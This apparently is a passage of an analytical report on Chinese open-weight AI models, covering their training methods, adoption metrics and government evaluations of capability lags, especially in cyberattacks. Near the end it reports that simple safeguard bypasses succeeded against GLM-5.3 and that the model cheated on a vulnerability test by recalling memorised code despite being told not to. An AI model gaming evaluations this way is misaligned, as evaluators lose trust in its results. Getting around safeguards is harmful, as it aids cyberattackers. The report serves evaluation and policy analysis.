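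*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* provides the best outside evidence for Muon. It tested Muon on Nvidia's 30-billion-weight Nemotron design and on a 72-billion-weight model. Muon performed as well as AdamW or better, and benefited more from processing larger batches of text at once. The largest test used about a sixtieth of the computation used to train K2.

*Motif 3* (2026), which describes a South Korean model, reports that QK-Clip shrank some key-projection weights almost to zero in early tests. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 but left out QK-Clip because V4's attention design allows a simpler way to control attention scores. Muon itself was hard to run efficiently across many chips. Jordan and colleagues estimated that it would add only 0.5% to the computation for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. *Dion* (2025) points out that this estimate assumes no two chips do the same work, whereas existing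 software made many chips repeat it. Motif's developers avoided this repetition by assigning each matrix to a single chip.

K3 uses another variant of Muon that treats each attention head separately. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that K3's overall "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times K2's. That figure also reflects changes to the attention, experts, training data and training methods, so it does not show how much Muon contributed.

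### What was new

| Method | Earlier work | What the Chinese laboratories added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google research, including GShard | Many small experts with a shared one; balancing by bias |
| Latent attention | Google's multi-query and grouped-query attention | One compressed record from which the model derives all keys and values |
| 8-bit training | Research by Microsoft, Nvidia and others | A separate scale for each small block, in a very large model |
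| Sparse attention | Fixed windows of recent text, as in Ai2's Longformer | A trained indexer that selects the relevant entries |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues | Weight decay, adjusted updates and QK-Clip |

Latent attention and the indexer are the most original of these methods. Muon and 8-bit training were known ideas that Chinese laboratories mainly helped by making them work in much larger models, which is difficult and expensive.

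Chinese laboratories have continued to borrow from American ones. DeepSeek trained V3 and V4 to predict more than one token at a time, a technique it adapted from researchers at Meta. For V4, it also used a modification to attention that it credits partly to OpenAI, and a form of distillation for which it cites Thinking Machines Lab.

### Who adopted the methods

The clearest examples of adoption come from two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have each built a flagship model partly with the other's methods. Moonshot's K2 is closely modelled on DeepSeek's V3, with the same number of layers, the same kind of attention and one shared expert per layer. DeepSeek used the Muon optimizer for V4 and cites Moonshot's work on it.

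In Europe, Mistral based Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on DeepSeek-V3's architecture but used fewer, larger experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes the Chimera models, which a German company made by combining the weights of several DeepSeek models. The company could do this because DeepSeek had released models with the same architecture.

The evidence from American model developers is weaker. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a model from an American start-up, cites Moonshot's work, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the chipmaker AMD, cites three DeepSeek reports. These citations show that the developers knew of the work, but not that they used the methods. However, GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, has clearly spread to American software, since TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, includes a version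 of it.

The methods have also spread through the software that runs models. A server needs special code for each new kind of attention, so Moonshot contributed code for K3 to vLLM, an open-source program that began at the University of California, Berkeley. DeepSeek published MegaMoE, which lets chips exchange data while they calculate, and reports that this makes mixture-of-experts models 1.5 to 1.7 times faster in general use. DeepSeek tested the technique on Nvidia and Huawei chips but published its code for Nvidia chips, which American companies can use directly.

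In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched papers and patents for references to Chinese models. Researchers at American companies often mention these models in papers, but American patents hardly ever do. Jin and colleagues suggest that companies avoid naming Chinese models in legal documents, so patents understate how much companies use the models. The gap may also reflect delay, since patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing. A mention of Qwen or DeepSeek does not show that a company used the methods behind the model.

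### Did publication help American companies as much?

An efficient method gives a larger absolute gain to a company with more chips. If two companies both halve the computing power they need for training, the one with ten times as many chips gains ten times as much extra capacity, but its relative lead stays the same. American companies would gain less than this if they already had equivalent methods. Outsiders cannot check whether they did, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the designs of their best models.

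Better hardware can also make a published design more useful. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips constantly send tokens to one another, so the model's speed depends heavily on the connections between them. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user on the kind of network DeepSeek had, and at most about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips much more closely. No real system would reach either figure, but the comparison suggests that American companies, which can buy such systems freely, could get more out of DeepSeek's design than DeepSeek itself.

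Some of DeepSeek's other work is less useful to companies with faster connections between their chips. Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800 chips so that it could legally export them. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four groups of eight chips, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for communication.

### Did the chip shortage cause the innovations?

DeepSeek's communication software is the strongest evidence that the export controls pushed Chinese laboratories towards efficiency, because it dealt with a limitation that resulted directly from the controls. More broadly, Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards efficiency topics, such as compressing models and running them more cheaply, after the controls of October 2022. But ChatGPT appeared only weeks later and would have increased interest in running large models cheaply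 even without the controls, so the study does not show that the controls caused the shift.

The origins of these methods suggest that a shortage of chips is not the only reason to develop them. Mixture of experts, grouped-query attention and Muon all came from researchers who faced no export controls. Computing is expensive for everyone, so companies with plenty of chips also have reason to use them efficiently. Moonshot says it chose Muon because high-quality text is running short and a model must learn more from each token. The chip shortage probably made efficiency more urgent for Chinese laboratories and influenced which problems they solved first, but they would have had good reasons to work on most of these methods without it.

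## How did the lead in open models pass to Chinese developers, and how is it measured?

Chinese developers overtook American ones in total downloads of open-weight language models in the summer of 2025, but many users had begun moving from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen almost a year earlier. The size of the Chinese lead depends on the measure. About 70% of new derivative models are built on a Chinese model, but American companies spend less than 4% of their AI model budgets on Chinese open models, because nearly all of that money goes to closed American models.

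### From Llama to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed figures, covering about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Its main source is Hugging Face, which publishes each model's downloads and, for many derivatives, the name of the original. The report grew out of a campaign for American investment in open models, and a wide Chinese lead strengthens the case for that investment, but anyone can check which models were included.

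The popularity of Mistral 7B and Mixtral gave European models an early lead, with 58% of new derivatives in January 2024. Meta took over with Llama 3 in April and Llama 3.1 in July, and its share reached 44% that August.

Qwen's share of new derivatives was 1% in January 2024. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 that September, and from May 2025 Qwen's share stayed at 40% or more. In February 2026 it was 69%, while Meta's had fallen to 11%. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 attracted different users, who wanted a very large model and mostly paid a host to run it. In June 2025, DeepSeek's models handled 75.6% of the tokens that went to the leading open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services.

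Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as Qwen 3. Its two published models had 109 billion and 400 billion weights, too many for most personal computers, while the Qwen 3 family began at 0.6 billion. Meta drew criticism for entering a specially tuned version on Arena instead of the one it published. Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter had peaked at 37.4% in January 2025. By August, no Llama model was among the ten most used open models there.

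Meta then changed course. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By the end of that year Meta had stopped updating or supporting Llama, according to *8 plots that explain the state of open models* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family. The first model from Meta's rebuilt laboratory, Muse Spark, appeared in spring 2026, and O'Reilly (2026) described it as designed for integration with Meta's own products. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark Open until that October.

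| Developers' region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Qwen passed Llama in downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million. Qwen accounts for about four-fifths of downloads of Chinese models. Without it, Chinese models would have had roughly 200 million downloads, far fewer than American ones.

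Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, whose large models attracted most of the attention after mid-2025, account for a very small share of downloads. They matter more among the largest and most capable models. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Hugging Face finding that the top open model by size and capability came from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of 2026.

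### Why users switched

The range of sizes was probably the main reason for Qwen's popularity. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, because they are cheap to run and easy to build into other software. The Qwen 3 family has 66 models. In February 2026, six of the small ones had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Size also explains why Qwen is so far ahead of other Chinese families, which are also free to download but include few small models.

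Alibaba also released new models often, with major versions in September 2024, April 2025 and February 2026 and updates in between. Frequent releases can't have been enough by themselves, because Google and Mistral kept publishing open models over the same period and their adoption stagnated.

Interconnects attributes the shift mainly to quality, because Chinese open models have been the best available on most benchmarks since late 2024. A small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use when the alternatives are free to try. The quality explanation fits the success of DeepSeek's large models particularly well. It also fits the timing better than Llama 4's failure does, since Qwen was already gaining on Llama months before Llama 4 came out.

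Licences seem to have mattered less. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and developers of derivatives had to put "Llama" at the start of the name. The MIT and Apache licences that Chinese companies adopted in 2025 have neither requirement. But Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's success partly to its permissive licence, so its terms can't have been a serious obstacle for many users. Similarly, Moonshot tightened its licence in 2026, yet American companies spent more on Kimi that year than on any other open family, though the new terms mainly affect firms that sell access to the model.

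Qwen and Llama were both free to download, so price can't explain why someone chose one over the other, but it matters to customers who pay a host by the token. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes the global spread of Chinese AI to low prices as well as open release. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of the results, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that the cheaper model is good enough for much routine work, such as summarising documents or answering customers.

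The same prices help explain why the leading American companies kept their best models closed. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together take in $122.7 billion a year from companies' use of AI. If they published their weights, other hosts could take some of that revenue. DeepSeek had much less revenue to lose, about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Nolan. American developers also give safety as a reason. Both reasons lead to the same decision, so the decision alone isn't evidence of which mattered more.

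American policy may have helped Chinese developers slightly, although their open models had already been ahead for almost a year by June 2026. That month, export controls kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 soon after the controls began. Arena's Angelopoulos told Fortune (2026) that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor".

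### What a download count includes

Hugging Face counts every web request for a model's files as a download. A software company that runs automatic tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times without anyone using it, while a bank that copies a model to its own servers and runs it for years may add only one download. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, and Lambert and Brand's figures leave out other sites such as ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face in China. The counts therefore exaggerate the use of small models and miss much of the private use of large ones, as well as some use inside China.

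A change in Lambert and Brand's method makes the date when China overtook the United States less certain. They removed abnormal spikes from the download data up to 10 July 2025, but not from later data. China passed the United States in late July, just after the change, and Qwen is known for large spikes. Interconnects reports spikes of more than 10 million downloads for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of Qwen's most popular small models. Growth since the change is probably overstated, more so for Qwen than for others. The shift in derivatives doesn't depend on this filtering and began well before July.

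The choice of which models to count can change which developer ranks first. A count by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, put OpenAI first. Interconnects attributes this mainly to GPT-2, a 2019 model that programs still download in huge numbers. Lambert and Brand exclude it because they count only language models released after ChatGPT.

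*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) filters downloads the most carefully. The study, by academic researchers and Hugging Face staff, covers 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators. It uses Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. Its rankings also exclude downloads of models more than a year old. Most of these downloads come from outdated automatic software. For example, the popular program vLLM downloads an old Meta model during its tests, although hardly anyone still uses that model.

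Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. This lead is far narrower than the one Lambert and Brand found, mainly because individuals and international online groups accounted for another 57.6%. Many of them repackage other developers' work. The largest, LM Studio's community account, publishes versions of well-known models for personal computers and had 16.4% of all downloads. In a Hugging Face (2026) report based partly on the same research, Chinese models have 41% of downloads over the past year, probably because repackaged versions are counted under the original developer and the data covers later months.

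DeepSeek led Qwen in the filtered ranking, 9.6% to 4.6%, but in Lambert and Brand's figures Qwen has several times as many downloads as DeepSeek. The period included the excitement over R1, which favoured DeepSeek, and repackaged copies of Qwen count towards other accounts. Even so, a reversal this large suggests that automatic and repeated requests for small models make up a good part of Qwen's download total.

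Companies' own figures are larger still. Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, according to Rai (2026), over three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen from late 2023 to March 2026. Many of the more than 460 models Alibaba has published are not language models, so Lambert and Brand would exclude them. Rai also reports over 300,000 Qwen derivatives. A Hugging Face report from the same month, quoted by Constellation Research, found 151,448, half as many but 4.7 times the number for Llama. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026.

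Most derivatives have very few users. theCUBE Research reports that about 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of all models receive 99.2% of the downloads. Lambert and Brand count any derivative with more than five downloads. Qwen's large share of derivatives is therefore good evidence of which models developers choose to experiment with, but weaker evidence of which models they use in products.

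### Popularity adjusted for size and age

A model with 1.5 billion weights typically gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. To compare them more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has received t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among models in the same size class, b, at the same age. A score of 2 means a model has had twice as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its size class had at the same age.

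| Model | Developer | Size class (billion weights) | RAM after 7 days | Later RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 100–250 | 19.2 | 20.3 (180 days) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 100–250 | 17.0 | 11.0 (60 days) |
| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax | 100–250 | 4.2 | 0.8 (90 days) |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | over 250 | 5.9 | 7.4 (90 days) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | over 250 | 1.6 | 9.6 (90 days) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | over 250 | 4.2 | 5.9 (90 days) |
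| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | over 250 | below 1 | below 1 |

The two American models did far better than DeepSeek V3.2, and Lambert and Brand conclude that American models are relatively popular even long after release. The table supports this for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, but it also lists several successful Chinese models, including GLM-5, which briefly scored 20.2 a month after its release. OpenAI and Nvidia also chose a size with little competition. By 23 May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the next most popular model in its class, an old Mistral model, had 6.1 million.

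DeepSeek V3.2 started slowly but had 16 million downloads by the same date, the fourth-highest total among models with more than 250 billion weights. The RAM scores show that users will quickly adopt an American open model if it suits their hardware. The Chinese lead therefore seems to have more to do with how few such models American companies had published than with loyalty to particular developers.

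### Tokens on OpenRouter

Token counts measure use, which downloads do not. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter gave them data on only the ten most used open models each month, so the figure leaves out less popular models and all closed ones. The share can also change quickly, since a model that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of the tokens by January.

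A 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which counted closed models as well as open ones, found that Chinese open models had grown from 1.2% of all tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% at their peak. The ARY News article *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* wrongly presented this as a share of worldwide use. OpenRouter's data doesn't cover use of ChatGPT or any other app, or what companies buy directly from developers and large cloud providers. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use this data because OpenRouter's selection of models and user base are limited, and its usage is skewed towards models whose developers don't offer an API elsewhere.

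The Chinese share has grown a great deal since then. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion, or 9%, and models lower in the ranking handled the remaining 38%. Chinese models came first for the thirtieth consecutive week. A year earlier, only one of the top nine had been Chinese.

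Much of this traffic comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. Agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent may re-read its earlier work dozens or hundreds of times, so a trillion tokens now represents fewer finished tasks than it did when people typed most of the requests. Developers also have a strong reason to use a cheap model for such repetitive work. One inexpensive DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion tokens in that November week, nearly a third of the total.

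The order on OpenRouter is different when models are ranked by spending. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) notes that Claude models took the largest share of spending in most categories of work. In coding, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1%, and the most used DeepSeek model only 5.2%.

### Where people use Chinese models

Download statistics classify models by the developer's country, so they don't show where the users are. Scientific papers give some evidence of this because they list their authors' institutions. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models and trained software to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. About 40% of them used a single family of models, and these show most clearly which models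 researchers choose when they aren't comparing them.

Among papers that used only one model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. The share using open-weight families rose to 44.0%, and half of those papers used Qwen. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

Much of the increase came from China. After adjustment for other differences between papers, an estimated 37.1% of 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers without such a link used other open models twice as often as Chinese ones (18.5%), so Chinese developers had not yet replaced Western ones as the main source of open models for this kind of research outside China.

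By contrast, Jin and colleagues searched papers and found that American and Chinese researchers referred to Chinese models about equally often. A reference can be a passing mention or one entry in a long comparison, so Dunivin's figures are better evidence of use. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Jin and colleagues found that developers in both countries took up new open models at similar rates just after release, but uptake levelled off sooner in the United States.

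### What American companies pay for

Menlo's survey covers both closed and open models. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share of American companies' tokens that went to open models rose from 11% to 19%, but the share of their model spending fell from 6% to 4%. At the prices Menlo reports, $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, 19% of tokens accounts for about 4% of spending.

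Chinese models took 89% of the spending on open models, or about 3.6% of all model spending. Kimi had 61% of open-model spending, DeepSeek 15% and GLM 11%. Qwen, by far the most downloaded family, had 3%, less than Llama's 7%. Companies can run small Qwen models on their own computers, and a survey of payments to model providers would not record that use.

Anthropic received 55% of companies' spending on API access, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Total corporate spending on AI reached $177 billion a year, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo invests in Anthropic and benefits if others believe that closed models are winning, but a second source with a different method has similar results.

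Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, analyses what its American business customers buy. It can't identify every purchase of a Chinese model, so it counts payments to platforms that offer many models, including open ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. By August the share was 6.4%. The platforms also sell access to closed models, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* acknowledges that the true number of Ramp customers using open models is probably lower. Very few businesses pay DeepSeek directly. Its share in Ramp's data reached 0.3% during the excitement about DeepSeek in January 2025 and soon fell to 0.1%, according to The Decoder.

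By contrast, 44.8% of all businesses in the data paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). In the summer, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that companies buying AI for the first time still chose American developers.

Ramp's method misses some important uses, including models that companies download and run themselves and Chinese models inside American products. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, for example, built its own model from a large Chinese one, and the information company Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to review documents, a task for which it had previously used Claude.

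In June, the businesses that use these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical business that pays for AI. So far they have mostly added open models to closed ones, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic that month. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers, so the two companies would lose a lot of money if even a few of the largest buyers moved their work to Chinese models.

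## How close are Chinese open models to the American frontier, and how much is owed to distillation?

In government tests published between May and July 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as American models released four to eight months before them. The gap is almost zero in contest mathematics and much wider in building cyberattacks, though Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, narrowed the cyberattack gap. American agencies credit much of the Chinese progress to distillation of American models. Chinese companies very probably trained on the outputs of American models, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of their own models' ability came from that training.

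### How testers turn scores into months

Testers measure a capability lag by finding the first American model that scored as well as the Chinese one and counting the months between their release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. In cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

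An "overall" level needs some way of combining tests of very different difficulty. CAISI borrows one from school examinations, called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

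CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026, using nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. The closest American match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

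DeepSeek's published scores made V4 Pro look better. Based on those scores, CAISI calculated that the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models, as quoted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute.

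Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's suite includes PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. No developer can have trained on its tasks. V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a public set of contest mathematics problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. Developers may have trained on material resembling the public tests, deliberately or not. Some of these tests have also become too easy, and when every model scores above 90%, the results can't show which is better.

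GLM-5.2's results follow the same pattern:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford contest mathematics | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
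| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

CAISI has an interest in the result too, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Outsiders also can't check a private test. But CAISI fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. CAISI also reported findings that favour the Chinese models. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. To check that it was running the Chinese models properly, CAISI reproduced some of their developers' scores. On mathematics it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it.

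Release dates are an imperfect measure of who is ahead. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The comparison also favours American models in one respect, because CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers therefore get less help with cyberattacks than CAISI's testers did.

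### Cyber skills

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the most detailed estimate of the lag in cyber skills. It covers 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a whole company network. The tasks range from exercises for people with little security experience to problems that call for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step route through them, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

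| Chinese model | Tester and skill | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, network attack | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
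| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber skills. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model that stalls halfway may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long task.

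AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their developers can restrict who uses it, and security teams can find and fix flaws. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before an open model came close to it.

A constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability if American models improve faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched only models older than these, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps. AISI's finding that the cyber lag had shortened is therefore consistent with the CFR's suggestion that the overall gap may be widening.

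UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* puts K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. ExploitBench measures how far models get towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models 76% on average. K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

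On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulation has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it's easier than attacking a well-run company. K3's estimated cyber level is also less certain than the other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

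An average also understates what a patient user can do with a cheap model. AISI estimates that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could try about 70 times with V4 Pro, although repetition doesn't help with a step the model can never complete. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't adapt its set-up to each one.

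### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access before it published the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model has the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from later stages of training. Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws. It outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, but both beat it on ExploitBench.

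*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attack programs without human help, as Mythos Preview had done. Simple attempts to get around its safeguards succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers think open ones are dangerous, but outside evaluations support its ranking of GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Doubling GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score from CAISI's July assessment would give about 43%, slightly above GPT-5.5 and below Mythos Preview. This is only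 a rough guide, because the Japanese measure may differ.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several connected stages. The model completed three at least once and refused none. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading models. Irregular had begun to see similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3.

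Irregular also found a reason to distrust high scores for finding software flaws. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training, which can reveal the planted flaw. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code even when the testers had forbidden it. Closed models recall code too, so this doesn't necessarily exaggerate GLM-5.3's standing against them. But a score on known flaws in public software, such as CyberGym's, is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a working attack.

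The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that one could no longer assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity. The evidence supports this for building attack programs. The announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 came about four months apart. The Chinese models seem to be further behind in long attacks on whole networks, where the model must plan and recover from mistakes. The gap is also uneven in ordinary programming. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects.

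### Safeguards and known misuse

The open models' safeguards did little to stop the government testers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved developing attack code, which didn't state a harmful aim. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct, so these results don't show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

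Z.ai said GLM-5.3's protections include systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks, according to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and AISI says users can often undo it easily.

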